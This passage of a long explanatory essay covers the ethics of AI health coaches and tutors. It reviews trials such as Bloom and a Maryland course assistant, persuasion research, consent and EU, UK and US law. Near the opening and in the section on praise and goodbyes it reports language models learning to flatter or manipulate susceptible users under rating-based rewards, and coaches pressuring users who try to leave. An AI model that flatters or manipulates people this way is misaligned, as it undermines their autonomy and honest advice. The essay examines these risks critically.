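If ratings are part of the reward signal, the algorithm may learn to flatter users, or to manipulate those who are susceptible, as the language models in Williams, Carroll and colleagues' study did. A thumbs-down would be safer as a veto. If Victor rejects a message about his family, the software could stop sending him that kind of message, however well it works, until he says he wants it back. The operator would then not have to decide how much weight to give his displeasure. Victor would still have to notice that the message bothers him, and he may never press the button if he believes he deserves to feel guilty.

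## Tutors and coaches that persuade in conversation

When Victor gives a message a thumbs-down, the algorithm gets no information about why he disliked it. A coach built on a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can ask him. If he answers that the tablets sometimes leave him shaky, the coach can suggest that he ring his doctor. A library of prewritten texts can't do this unless someone foresaw his answer.

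A coach that talks can also agree on a goal with Victor instead of assigning him one, and praise something he actually did. But it can answer his every objection for as long as he keeps replying, whereas a nurse who thinks he should walk more will eventually drop the subject because she has other patients to see.

### Drawing out a person's own reasons

Many of these coaches borrow a method from human counselling called motivational interviewing, in which the counsellor gets clients to voice their own reasons for changing instead of giving them hers. She asks open questions, rephrases what the client said, and asks permission before offering advice. Counsellors often ask clients to rate how important a change is from 0 to 10. If a client rates walking more at 6, the counsellor asks why he didn't say 3. He then has to name his reasons for walking more, whereas "Why not 9?" would get him to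 list his reasons against it.

The method does well on the question about leaving Victor's motives intact, because the reasons are his own. But it isn't neutral, because the counsellor chooses which side of his mixed feelings he argues. That is fine if he has already said he wants to walk more. But if he skips tablets because he fears low blood sugar, and the coach asks only for his reasons to take them, it may talk him out of a good reason for caution. When he hasn't made up his mind, a fair coach would ask for his reasons both for and against.

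*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes GPTCoach, an early attempt to build the method into software. This chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4, conducts the opening conversation of an exercise coaching programme. It used the method's strategies effectively, and people liked the conversation and found it personal. But a single conversation isn't enough to tell whether anyone exercises more the following month.

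### Four weeks with Bloom

Bloom is an iPhone app that extends GPTCoach to coaching over several weeks. Before its coach, Beebo, replies, the software predicts which motivational interviewing strategy suits the moment, and the language model then writes a reply that uses it. The conversations follow Active Choices, a Stanford programme that human counsellors usually deliver by phone. After a first conversation, the user has regular check-ins to set and review weekly goals and work out what got in the way.

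Bloom also uses these conversations to write the user's exercise plans and notifications. Most earlier systems personalised their advice with numbers such as step counts, but Bloom can adapt to a user who mentions that she hates gyms or looks after her father on Tuesdays.

Jörke and colleagues randomly assigned 54 people to use either Bloom or a version without the language model for four weeks. The control version kept the goals, plans, charts, notifications and a lock-screen garden that grows as the user makes progress. This is a demanding test of the coach, because the control version already had most of the usual motivational features.

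People who had the coach came to believe more strongly that their activity was good for their health. They also reported enjoying exercise more, counting more kinds of activity as exercise, and being kinder to themselves when they missed a goal. They completed slightly more of their planned activities and spent over five times as long in the app.

However, participants with the coach did not become more active than the control group. Both groups exercised more than before the study, and the proportion of participants who met the recommended 150 minutes a week doubled, but data from their wearable devices showed no clear advantage for those with the coach.

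The study was too small to rule out a difference between the groups. With about 27 people in each group, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.76 standard deviations, which is larger than most of the effects in earlier sections. Jörke and colleagues say they did not design it to establish such differences. They suggest that the coach changed attitudes that come before lasting changes in behaviour. That may be right, but people who spent a month discussing exercise with a friendly coach may also have learned to speak well of exercise.

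Bloom still did something valuable for autonomy if its users really came to count more kinds of activity. Nguyen's friends with Fitbits let a step count narrow their idea of a good day, whereas Bloom's users seem to have broadened theirs. The study is also a reason to be careful about designers' goals, because the coach would look like a great success if judged by time in the app but would show no benefit yet if judged by exercise.

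Coaching from a language model is not always good. Jörke and colleagues cite a study of the coach sold by WHOOP, a maker of fitness trackers, in which users complained that its answers were generic and that it emphasized performance too much.

### What students said back

People can argue with a conversational coach, and many do. In *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue*, Shah, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,352 messages that 38 university students exchanged with a wellbeing coach over one week. The coach ran on OpenAI's models and had instructions to ask open questions, help students refine their goals and suggest practical strategies. The researchers classified only the students' messages, about half of the total, and could put a message in more than one category.

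| What the student did | Share of students' messages | Students who did it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Took the initiative, such as deciding the next step | 20.8% | 37 |
| Stated a choice, preference or boundary | 10.5% | 37 |
| Changed or rejected a suggestion | 5.8% | 30 |
| Accepted a suggestion more or less unchanged | 4.9% | 30 |
| Revealed feelings | 3.3% | 26 |
| Kept returning to the same worry | under 1% | 5 |

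Students changed or rejected suggestions slightly more often than they accepted them. One student doubted they could finish the assignments by 9 p.m. and objected that the deadline added pressure. Shah and colleagues advise designers to treat such replies as engagement, not as resistance to overcome. A coach that follows this advice would offer a later deadline or drop the idea instead of arguing for it.

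These counts show what students typed but not what influenced them. A student can make many small decisions within a conversation whose topics the coach largely chose. The categories are also generous, since a student who declined to discuss anything else because they were tired counted as expressing autonomy. The students were volunteers without severe symptoms of depression, and they could stop whenever they liked. Tess might push back less against a tutor if she thought her teacher would read the conversation.

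### When the coach is one part of a package

*An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis et al., 2025) compared an automated programme with human coaching in 368 adults with prediabetes, meaning blood sugar that is raised but not yet in the diabetic range. In the automated programme, 31.7 percent met the trial's goals, compared with 31.9 percent of those referred to human coaches.

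A reinforcement learning algorithm chose notifications for each person, as PEARL's did, and the programme also included an app and a connected scale. The software held no conversations, so the result doesn't show that conversational AI succeeded. With about 184 people in each group, the uncertainty is around 9.5 percentage points either way, so one programme could be moderately better than the other.

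The trial also had no group without a programme, so it can't show how much either programme helped. *Digital Educational Strategies to Implement Evidence-Based Care for Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* reports that people using diabetes-prevention apps lost an average of 1.85 kilograms more than comparison groups, with no meaningful effect on long-term blood sugar. Even if the automated programme did work, people may have lost weight because they weighed themselves every morning, and the algorithm may have added nothing.

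The same difficulty arises with an app that combines an AI coach with payments for controlling blood pressure. If its users' blood pressure falls by 6 points more than that of people without the app, the whole difference might be due to the coach, the payments, or the habit of measuring blood pressure at home. The parts might also work only together, for example if the payments get people to open the app and the coach then helps them. BE ACTIVE could separate the effects of its game and its financial incentives because it also tested each alone.

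Trials of the separate parts give some reason for doubt. *Artificial intelligence applications in exercise and physical activity for public health*, a review, describes a trial by Persell and colleagues with 333 adults who had uncontrolled high blood pressure. Both groups measured their pressure at home. One group used an app with a conversational coach, and the other used an app that only tracked results. After six months, systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers) was 2.0 points lower in the coached group, with an interval from 4.9 lower to 0.8 higher. As in Bloom, the clearer effect was on how people felt. The coached group became more confident that they could control their blood pressure. The coach predates today's language models, so a newer one might do better.

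Payments had a similarly disappointing result in BETTER-BP, a trial with 400 patients at three New York community clinics. NYU Langone, the hospital system that ran the trial, reports that the chance to win cash doubled patients' use of their medicine but that blood pressure fell by a similar amount in patients who weren't offered that chance. An insurer that combined payments with an AI coach in one app could advertise any improvement as the AI's work.

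### An assistant that may have lowered grades

The University of Maryland's provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked the education researcher Jing Liu to study an AI assistant before the university offered it to all 40,000 of its students, Barshay reports. Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add the assistant to their courses in the autumn of 2025. Tess's school might be less careful and assume that an optional assistant can do no harm, since pupils who don't want it can ignore it.

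*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports results for 2,379 students. The tutor used OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew its answers from course materials that the professor selected. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses the loss was 0.29 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The estimated losses were more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

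Students with access to the assistant also used the course website less. In sections of the same course, they were active on fewer days (down by 0.51 standard deviations) and participated much less in discussions, assignments and quizzes (down by 0.90).

Liu and colleagues suspect that the assistant displaced activities that would have taught students more. About 74 percent of requests were for information, explanations or solutions. Only 11 percent involved practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1 percent were for feedback on the student's own work. Students who used the assistant were also more likely than their classmates to report asking their instructors fewer questions. A student who gets a quick answer from the assistant may never go to the professor, who would have noticed that she had misunderstood the whole chapter.

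Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out a serious problem with this explanation. Only about 15 percent of the students who could use the assistant ever did, and some 40 percent of those had just one session. If the whole loss fell on the users, their grades would have had to drop by an average of about 1.9 standard deviations to lower the overall average by 0.29 standard deviations (0.29 divided by 0.15). A drop that large would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3 percent, in many cases after a single session.

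So either the assistant affected students who never opened it, or something else explains most of the difference. A professor who thinks students have help available might set fewer quizzes, leaving students fewer activities to take part in. The trial also assigned only 30 professors, despite having many students, so a few strict graders in one group could shift the averages by chance. The results are a good reason to test an assistant before buying it for everyone, but weak evidence that talking to one makes students learn less.

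They are even weaker evidence about tutoring. The assistant gave students answers by default. It also had a tutor mode that guided them towards an answer, but only two professors ended the term with it on. The default strongly affected the teachers, which is relevant to designers who worry about nudging students.

Other trials have found benefits. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, studied 334 university students preparing for an exam with money at stake. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who had to read the material alone before using the tutor did worse than those who could use it from the start. This is evidence against the view that a tutor should always make students struggle first, although preparing for one exam is a much shorter task than taking a course.

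A chatbot can also direct students towards human help. In Meyer, Page and colleagues' *Let's Chat*, a chatbot without generative AI sent messages to students in large courses. Their final grades rose, and they made more use of support such as tutoring. Maryland's assistant responded only when students asked it something, and they mostly asked for answers. The comparison suggests that getting students to act matters more than fluent conversation, though the two trials differed in many other ways.

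Evidence on children of Tess's age is still limited. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 causal studies of generative AI in education, up from 20 in its March review. Only five of the new studies on AI for students took place in American schools.

Respecting what students want now can conflict with protecting their abilities. Pupils mostly ignored Khanmigo's questions, and Maryland's users mostly wanted answers. A tutor could let Tess choose between a hint and a full solution, and explain that she is likely to remember more if she tries the hint first. She could still take the full solution on a bad evening, and her teacher could see whether she ever solved a problem without one.

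### How persuasive software can be

The coaches in these trials mostly had modest effects, but language models can be very persuasive when their operators set out to persuade. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared covert with open persuasion in an experiment with 3,160 people. One chatbot argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, without telling them it was trying to change their minds. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

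This is good news for people who worry mainly about secret influence, but it also means that requiring a coach to work in the open may do little to limit its power. If Victor's coach says that it wants him to take his tablets and gives accurate reasons, it respects his autonomy even if the reasons persuade him completely. Being open about that aim doesn't excuse exaggerating his risk of a stroke.

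The results on politics apply only partly to health and study. Many people have no firm opinion on an economic policy and lose nothing by changing their answer to a survey. Giving money is closer to what a health coach asks for, because it costs something, but a donor has to be persuaded only once. Victor has to take his tablets again tomorrow, when the conversation is over and he is late for work. In Bloom, too, people's beliefs about exercise changed more clearly than how much they exercised.

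People can also check some of what a coach says against experience. If it promises Joan that speaking aloud will make conversation easier, she can test that at the next family lunch. Victor can't feel whether a statin is protecting his heart, so he depends much more on the coach's honesty.

The small effect of covert persuasion may not carry over to health coaches either. The policy came up only occasionally, whereas a health coach talks about health every day. The coach also usually pushes people towards something they already partly accept, and knows much more about why they hesitate. A trial could test this by having a coach covertly favour one of two equally good kinds of exercise and measuring which one people take up.

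Even honest argument can become pressure when it doesn't stop. Suppose Victor says he would rather not walk today. The coach suggests ten minutes instead of thirty, then a flatter route, and then asks how he will feel tonight if he stays in. Each reply is reasonable, but after the third he may agree to walk only to end the conversation. A simple rule would be for the coach to answer an objection once and then accept what he says. It could raise the subject again next week, or sooner if he asks.

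### Praise, goodbyes and attachment

Deci, Koestner and Ryan found that praise can strengthen interest. But praise is useful feedback only if the person could have failed to earn it. If a tutor calls every attempt brilliant, Tess doesn't learn which of her methods work. Flattery is more dangerous when Victor says he has stopped taking his tablets because he feels well. A coach that congratulates him on listening to his body supports his choice only superficially, because he may not know that high blood sugar often has no symptoms.

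Language models tend to agree with users partly because of how companies train them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that people rank a model's possible replies, and their rankings shape which replies the model learns to produce. People often prefer replies that agree with them. Before launch, a company could check how its coach responds when a test user cheerfully proposes something unwise.

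A coach can also pressure people when they say goodbye. If Joan types that she is stopping for tonight, her app could reply that her next review is on Thursday. Or it could ask whether she is leaving already, or say it was just starting to enjoy her stories about her son. Most people find it rude to walk away from a question, and a designer who wants longer sessions can exploit those manners even though there is nobody to offend. The company can avoid this by having the coach answer a goodbye briefly and without a question. If Joan says she wants to cancel, the coach should show her how before it asks why.

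Attachment is harder to judge because it can help. Many people keep going to a gym because they like the trainer. Jörke and colleagues found that the personal touches in Bloom increased engagement, but they warn of attachment and overreliance. Someone who feels that quitting would let a friend down can no longer do so easily, even if the app makes cancelling simple. She may also lose the coach overnight if the company changes the model or closes the service.

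Shah and colleagues warn that when coaching software seems to understand emotions, users may think it has a therapist's skills. They told their students at the start that the coach was not a therapist, and excluded anyone who scored 15 or higher on a standard depression questionnaire. Commercial apps usually don't screen users this way, and by the third week users can easily forget a disclaimer they saw at sign-up.

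Within a week, 26 of the 38 students had told the coach about their feelings. Victor might tell his coach that he has been skipping tablets to save money, as he would tell a friend, forgetting that the coach works for the insurer that sets his copayment.

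## Consent, refusal and what the law requires

Victor's insurer can point out that he agreed to share his information when he joined. He ticked a box under a page that listed his pill bottle, step counter and pharmacy claims as data the insurer would use "to provide and improve the programme". Ticking the box establishes that he consented to some use of his data, but not how much.

### Four things to agree to

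Someone who joins an incentive scheme might be agreeing to its goal, its method, the use of her data, or being experimented on. She may accept some of these and not others. A patient can want to take his tablets without wanting software to make him feel guilty about them. A mother can be glad that her daughter practises maths every day and still object to the vendor running trials on the girl.

Suppose these are the forms that Tess's mother and Victor signed:

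| | Tess's form | Victor's form |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | not mentioned, since the school had already placed her in the remedial period | "better health", although the algorithm maximises adherence |
| Method | nothing about points, streaks or the timing of reminders | "personalised support", with no word about learning which appeals work on him |
| Data | answers, requests for hints and time spent, shared with the vendor | pill bottle, steps and pharmacy claims |
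| Experiments | "to improve our products" | "to improve the programme" |

The line about data is the only part of the form that gives the student or the patient any definite information. Organisations include it because privacy law requires them to describe the data they collect.

The vague phrase about improvement can cover many activities. In January 2012, Facebook changed which posts 689,003 people saw, to test whether more cheerful or gloomier posts would affect what they wrote. When Adam Kramer and colleagues published the results in 2014, they said users had given informed consent by accepting the company's data policy. Forbes then reported that Facebook had added research to the policy only four months after the experiment. Many users were furious, even though the experiment's effect on them was tiny.

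Some of the anger at experiments is hard to defend. Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, found that people often disapproved of randomly comparing two policies even when they would have accepted either one for everyone. An insurer that sends all its patients an untested message is also trying something out on them, and it learns less. Victor has little to complain about if the insurer compares two polite reminders, but much more if it tests whether frightening him works or withholds help to see what happens.

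He can't avoid experiments altogether if the scheme uses a bandit algorithm, because the algorithm has to make some of its choices at random, as PEARL's did. The insurer could tell him, "On about one day in five we pick a message at random, to find out what helps."

Victor also cannot consent to everything on the first day. Sax argues that we should judge the continuing relationship between an app and its user, not each interaction separately, because the app gathers more information while the user's motives and expectations change. After a year, Victor's coach has information about him that neither of them could have listed at the start. It should ask for his consent again before using a new kind of data or a new kind of appeal.

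### Does telling people spoil the nudge?

Designers sometimes say that explaining their method would stop it from working. The philosopher Luc Bovens likewise observed in *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009) that nudges typically work best when people are unaware of them. He also noted that an organisation can disclose that it uses nudges without disclosing each one. A school might announce that its software uses nudges, for example, yet no pupil could recognise one. Bovens wanted a watchful person to be able to spot each nudge as it happened.

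Several experiments have tested whether preselecting an option still influences people who are told about it. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that tells doctors what treatment someone would want if they became too ill to say. Some forms had comfort preselected as the aim of care, and others had prolonging life. The researchers told some people about the preselection before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them choose again. The preselected option still influenced people's choices.

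In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Hendrik Bruns and colleagues report a laboratory experiment in which people could give some of the real money they earned towards cutting carbon emissions. The form suggested an amount, and this raised contributions. Telling people that the suggestion might influence them, what it was for, or both, did not significantly change its effect.

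Floor Kroese and colleagues (2016) moved healthy food next to the till in snack shops at a Dutch railway station, and in one shop they put up a sign explaining why. Healthy food sold better both with and without the sign, but sales of unhealthy food did not fall.

These results weaken the excuse for secrecy, at least for defaults and product placement, but they give less reason to think that openness protects people. Mary Steffel and colleagues (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, also found that disclosure left defaults about as powerful as before, apparently because people don't know how to correct for the influence. Prompting people to state their own preferences counteracted it more than disclosure did. To get Victor's real opinion on evening reminders, his coach should ask when he would like them before it suggests a time.

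Patrik Michaelsen's review *Transparency and Nudging* (2024) covers the later experiments and criticises their methods. Many asked for a single decision, often a hypothetical one, and a difference that isn't statistically significant can still be large enough to matter. None of the experiments described here tested anything like a coach that sends someone 200 messages and learns from each reply. Explaining a plain reminder is unlikely to weaken it much, since "we text you at breakfast because you said you forget" is just as good a reminder. Adding "we mention your daughter because you respond faster when you feel guilty" might well stop the message working or make Victor leave, and an operator who would be embarrassed to send that explanation has a good reason not to send the message.

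### Holding someone to an earlier choice

People sometimes ask in advance to be overruled. Ulysses told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release, because he knew the Sirens' song would make him want to steer towards the rocks. Someone who asks an app to lock her out of its settings at night, or who puts down a deposit, is doing the same on a small scale.

Students seem to want such arrangements. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch (2002), in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, let people on an executive course at MIT set their own deadlines for three papers, with a penalty for lateness. They could have chosen the last day of the course for all three without penalty, but most committed to earlier dates. It is less clear that such deadlines help. Alberto Bisin and Kyle Hyndman (2020) also found strong demand for self-imposed deadlines among students, but the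 deadlines did not appear to make them more likely to finish their tasks.

Ulysses is an easy case because the song would soon be over and he would be grateful to his crew. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a harder one. A young Russian nobleman will one day inherit land, and he wants to give it to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke and makes her promise never to do so. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. He has changed his mind without being tired or bewitched, and it is not obvious why his earlier decision should override his current one.

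An earlier choice can reasonably count against a later wish when the person foresaw and disowned that wish and it is likely to pass. How much harm a mistake would do also matters. Suppose that in January Victor asks his coach to text him a second time whenever he ignores the first text, "even if I tell you to leave me alone". One night in March he types "leave me alone". If he is merely tired, the January instruction was meant for this evening. If he feels shaky and is afraid to take the tablet, he has a reason he wasn't thinking about in January. Or he may have decided he no longer wants a coach.

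The software can't reliably detect which it is. It could send one more message asking whether something is wrong, and then stop. If he wants to leave because of his health or distress, that should take effect at once. Smaller requests, such as deleting a streak, can wait a few days. The arrangement could also lapse every three months unless he renews it.

An app company earns more from a user who can't leave, so it is badly placed to judge whether her wish to leave is genuine. Ulysses's sailors, who tied him to the mast at his own request, gained nothing by keeping him there. Dutch mental health law lets people with recurrent illness write a self-binding declaration authorising future treatment, but someone qualified must confirm that they were competent when they wrote it. No app checks that carefully when a user ticks a consent box, so no app should claim the authority to hold her to that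 consent when she wants to leave.

### Who agrees for a pupil

The school has less authority to choose Tess's goal as the scheme moves away from teaching. Her parents should also have a say in whether the scheme pays her for practice, sends reminders to her phone at nine in the evening, or lets the vendor use her for product research.

Parents are only a partial safeguard. They rarely see the software, and refusing can put the child at a disadvantage, for example if she has to do a worksheet alone while everyone else uses the tutor. A school should make sure it has a decent alternative for pupils whose parents say no before it asks for permission.

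Tess can give assent, a child's own agreement alongside an adult's permission. American rules for federally funded research define assent as affirmative agreement, so a child's failure to object doesn't count. But those rules exempt much research on normal educational practices in schools, and they generally don't apply to a company testing its own product with its own money. So a vendor could probably compare two kinds of streak on Tess's class without asking her or her mother.

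A 13-year-old may be quite capable of forming her own opinion. Lois Weithorn and Susan Campbell (1982) asked 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21 to make hypothetical decisions about medical treatment. The 14-year-olds reasoned about as well as the adults, while the 9-year-olds understood less but still tended to make sensible choices. However, these were calm interviews, and a child warned at bedtime that her forty-day streak is about to end has to decide under more pressure.

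Asking for a student's assent gives the school information that no adult has, such as whether the points make her feel stupid, and gives her some practice in running her own life. It doesn't entitle her to refuse to study algebra. The school should ask her only about things it will let her decide, such as whether she joins the vendor's trial. If it asks whether she is "happy to take part" and carries on when she says no, it teaches her that consent is a formality.

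### When saying no is expensive

Grading students on whether they use the tutor penalises those who refuse. If using it counts for 10 percent of the grade, a student who scores 85 percent on everything else and refuses the tutor gets 76.5 percent overall. She loses marks even if she learned the maths from a book. The school could remove most of that penalty by giving the marks for knowing the maths, however she learned it.

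Victor would lose his discount by refusing the coach. An insurer that knows who declined may also come to treat refusal as a sign of a careless patient. It should keep refusals out of any calculation of risk or price, and tell patients that it does so.

Patients who depend on a clinician can find it hard to refuse even when refusing costs them no money. When the doctor who manages Victor's diabetes recommends the coach, he may worry that she will think him uncooperative if he says no. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for research, requires someone independent of the relationship to seek consent when a patient depends on the researcher. A clinic could do the same for a coaching scheme by having a receptionist make the offer and not telling the doctor which patients declined.

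Shang and colleagues conclude that nudges in healthcare can be justified if patients have meaningful ways to opt out and the influence is proportionate. They also call for independent oversight, which suits schemes run by someone a patient would hesitate to refuse.

### European law on data and manipulation

The law protects only some of these choices. We can consider the hypothetical cases of Tess and Victor under the law of the European Union, then England, and then the United States.

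The main EU law on consent is the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. Consent must be specific, informed, freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. Using health data such as Victor's requires his explicit consent or one of a few other legal grounds. If he gets a discount for consenting, he may not have given his consent freely. Tess's school would usually rely on its public task of teaching instead of on consent, so her mother may have no chance to refuse. In both cases the law mainly governs the use of data, and it does not require that Victor accept the goal or that the streak be good for Tess.

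The AI Act comes closer to regulating how a scheme influences people. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, which is a high bar. A text that makes Victor feel guilty enough to take a tablet he needs wouldn't meet it, but a coach that frightened him into taking one while his blood sugar was dangerously low might.

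The bans cover effects as well as aims, so an insurer can break them even if nobody decided to frighten him. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give the example of a wellbeing chatbot meant to support a healthy lifestyle. If it exploits users' weaknesses and leads them into dangerous habits, such as exercising hard without rest or water, the ban may apply even if the provider never intended this. Another example is a game that analyses each child's behaviour to create unpredictable rewards that encourage compulsive play. Tess's streak could fall under the same ban if it did her comparable harm, but a few tedious evenings of easy exercises would not count. The Act also allows lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy carried out to medical standards with the patient's explicit consent.

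A separate ban stops schools and employers from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the guidelines, the ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions, posture and typing rhythm, but not from the meaning of what someone types. So an AI tutor may not use a webcam to infer that Tess is bored, but it may infer that she feels stupid if she writes "i'm so dumb". The guidelines also allow a language app outside school to infer emotions, unless a school requires its students to use it. Joan therefore has less protection than Tess on this point, and so does Victor at home.

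The Act will impose stricter duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. In education, these include AI that evaluates learning outcomes, even when it uses the results only to steer learning. Tess's tutor fits this description fairly well, though Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that not every AI system in education counts as high-risk. The duties were due to apply in August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that an amendment now in force has moved them to 2 December 2027.

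AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law has until 2 August 2028 to comply, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A coach that counts as a medical device could be in this group. The high-risk list also includes AI used for pricing and assessing risk in health insurance, which might apply to Victor's insurer if his score affects his premium. Neither scheme has to meet these duties before its deadline, and a system already on the market by then may be exempt unless its design changes significantly.

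### Europe's proposed off switch

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission published its draft Digital Fairness Act, which mentions streaks by name. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the act is still a proposal and that neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, has taken a position on it. If they adopt it, it would apply 12 months after entering into force.

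The draft Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal on children, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*. Article 17 of the draft Digital Fairness Act covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, and it mentions engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. Adults could switch such features off. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that the duty covers features designed to encourage compulsive use and those that a company could reasonably foresee would do so. It would bind any trader that targets EU consumers, wherever the trader is based.

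Joan would benefit most. Her app would have to let her keep the lessons and turn off the streak, as many Duolingo users have asked. This would apply even though she has never bought anything, because the draft treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this clarification in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. Before the proposal came out, 张 (2026), in *欧盟围堵算法成瘾*, a Chinese news report on the draft, listed AI that simulates relationships to prolong conversations among the features users could turn off. On that reading, she could also turn off a coach that says it misses her.

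A streak that users can turn off still stays on for everyone who never finds the setting. The Commission considered turning such features off by default for all users but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that this leaves users to protect themselves from features that companies design and test to keep them using the product. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, which became so tiresome that people blamed the privacy law behind them. She also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58 percent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in. That figure excludes everyone who opposed action, so it is weak evidence of what users in general want.

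ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, makes the opposite complaint, calling addictive design a made-up category. It argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that a test based on "excessive" use could apply to a good book. This is a fair objection to the word "addictive" and would have some force against a ban, but it is much weaker against requiring an off switch. Joan can prefer to learn Spanish without a streak whether or not she has a disorder. The comparison with a book is also weak, because a reader who finds a novel too gripping can already put it down without losing a 200-day streak.

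The best argument for an opt-in rule is that silence would no longer count as agreement. But if streaks started only on request, some people who would have liked one would miss out. An app could avoid guessing what new users want by asking them directly, with neither answer preselected.

The draft would also ban deceptive or manipulative interfaces in general and prohibit ten listed practices outright, including repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A coach that answered Victor's request to cancel with repeated pleas could break that rule. Unlike the AI Act's bans, the general ban on manipulative interfaces would not require proof of significant harm. The current EU directive on unfair commercial practices already covers some of these interfaces because it forbids misleading and aggressive conduct. Sax's dissertation examines whether the directive's concept of undue influence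 could apply to health apps that exploit their users' weaknesses.

How well the new law would protect someone in Victor's position depends partly on how courts read its test for vulnerable consumers. Sibony and colleagues approve of the test because it recognises that anyone can become vulnerable through personal circumstances, not only through age or disability. But the circumstance must be "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", and Victor's ordinary worry about money might not be grave enough. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that tiredness or loneliness can also change how people respond to pressure.

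The rule on personalised pricing is narrower still. It would apply where a trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable, and where harm is reasonably likely. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that traders would not have to collect extra data to find out whether a customer is a minor or vulnerable. So even if the rule covered payments to patients, an insurer could probably still look for the lowest payment each patient would accept.

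This law might do little for Tess, because it governs how traders treat consumers, and the vendor's customer is her school. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, may protect her more directly. According to Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, it would set rules on child-friendly design for social networks, video sharing, online games, app stores and AI chatbots. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors. If school tutors count as chatbots under the final text, Tess's tutor could still praise her work but could not pretend to be hurt when she logs off.

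For now, the main EU rule on design for children is Article 28 of the Digital Services Act. It requires online platforms open to minors, except those run by small firms, to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). A tutor that doesn't let pupils publish anything is probably not an online platform under the Digital Services Act, so the Act may not cover Tess.

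### Britain's code for children

If Tess lived in England, she could consent to an ordinary online service's use of her data without her parents' permission once she turned 13. In Ireland or Germany, she would have to be 16.

The UK's Children's Code, which services have had to follow since September 2021, applies to online services that people under 18 are likely to use. Its standard on nudge techniques restricts only nudges that lead children to give unnecessary personal data or weaken their privacy settings. A reminder to practise fractions does neither, and the code encourages nudges that support children's health and wellbeing.

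Another of its standards, on detrimental use of data, is more relevant to streaks. It warns against using personal data to keep children engaged, and says that services should offer the choice to continue in neutral terms, without suggesting that a child will lose out by stopping. "Your streak ends in one hour" plainly suggests a loss. If Tess had Joan's app on her own phone, she would have good grounds for complaint under the code.

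She would have a weaker one against the school's tutor. The regulator's guidance applies the code to education vendors that use pupils' data for their own purposes, but not to those that only carry out a school's instructions, so the code might apply to a streak at home but not to the same streak in class. Even where it applies, the code doesn't address whether practising algebra is a good goal or whether points will weaken a child's interest in it. It also doesn't protect Victor, because he is 58.

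### American rules on children's data

Tess is a year too old for the best-known protection in the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires online services to get a parent's verifiable consent before they collect personal information from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the act, tightened its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply. Companies now need separate parental consent before they disclose a child's data to others for purposes that aren't integral to the service, and they may not keep the data indefinitely.

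The Commission also proposed limits on using children's data for push notifications that prompt them to use a service more, but it left these out of the final rule. A 12-year-old can therefore get reminders about her streak without her parents separately agreeing to that use of her data. At school, the Commission's guidance lets the school consent in place of the parents, as long as the vendor uses the data for education and not for other commercial purposes.

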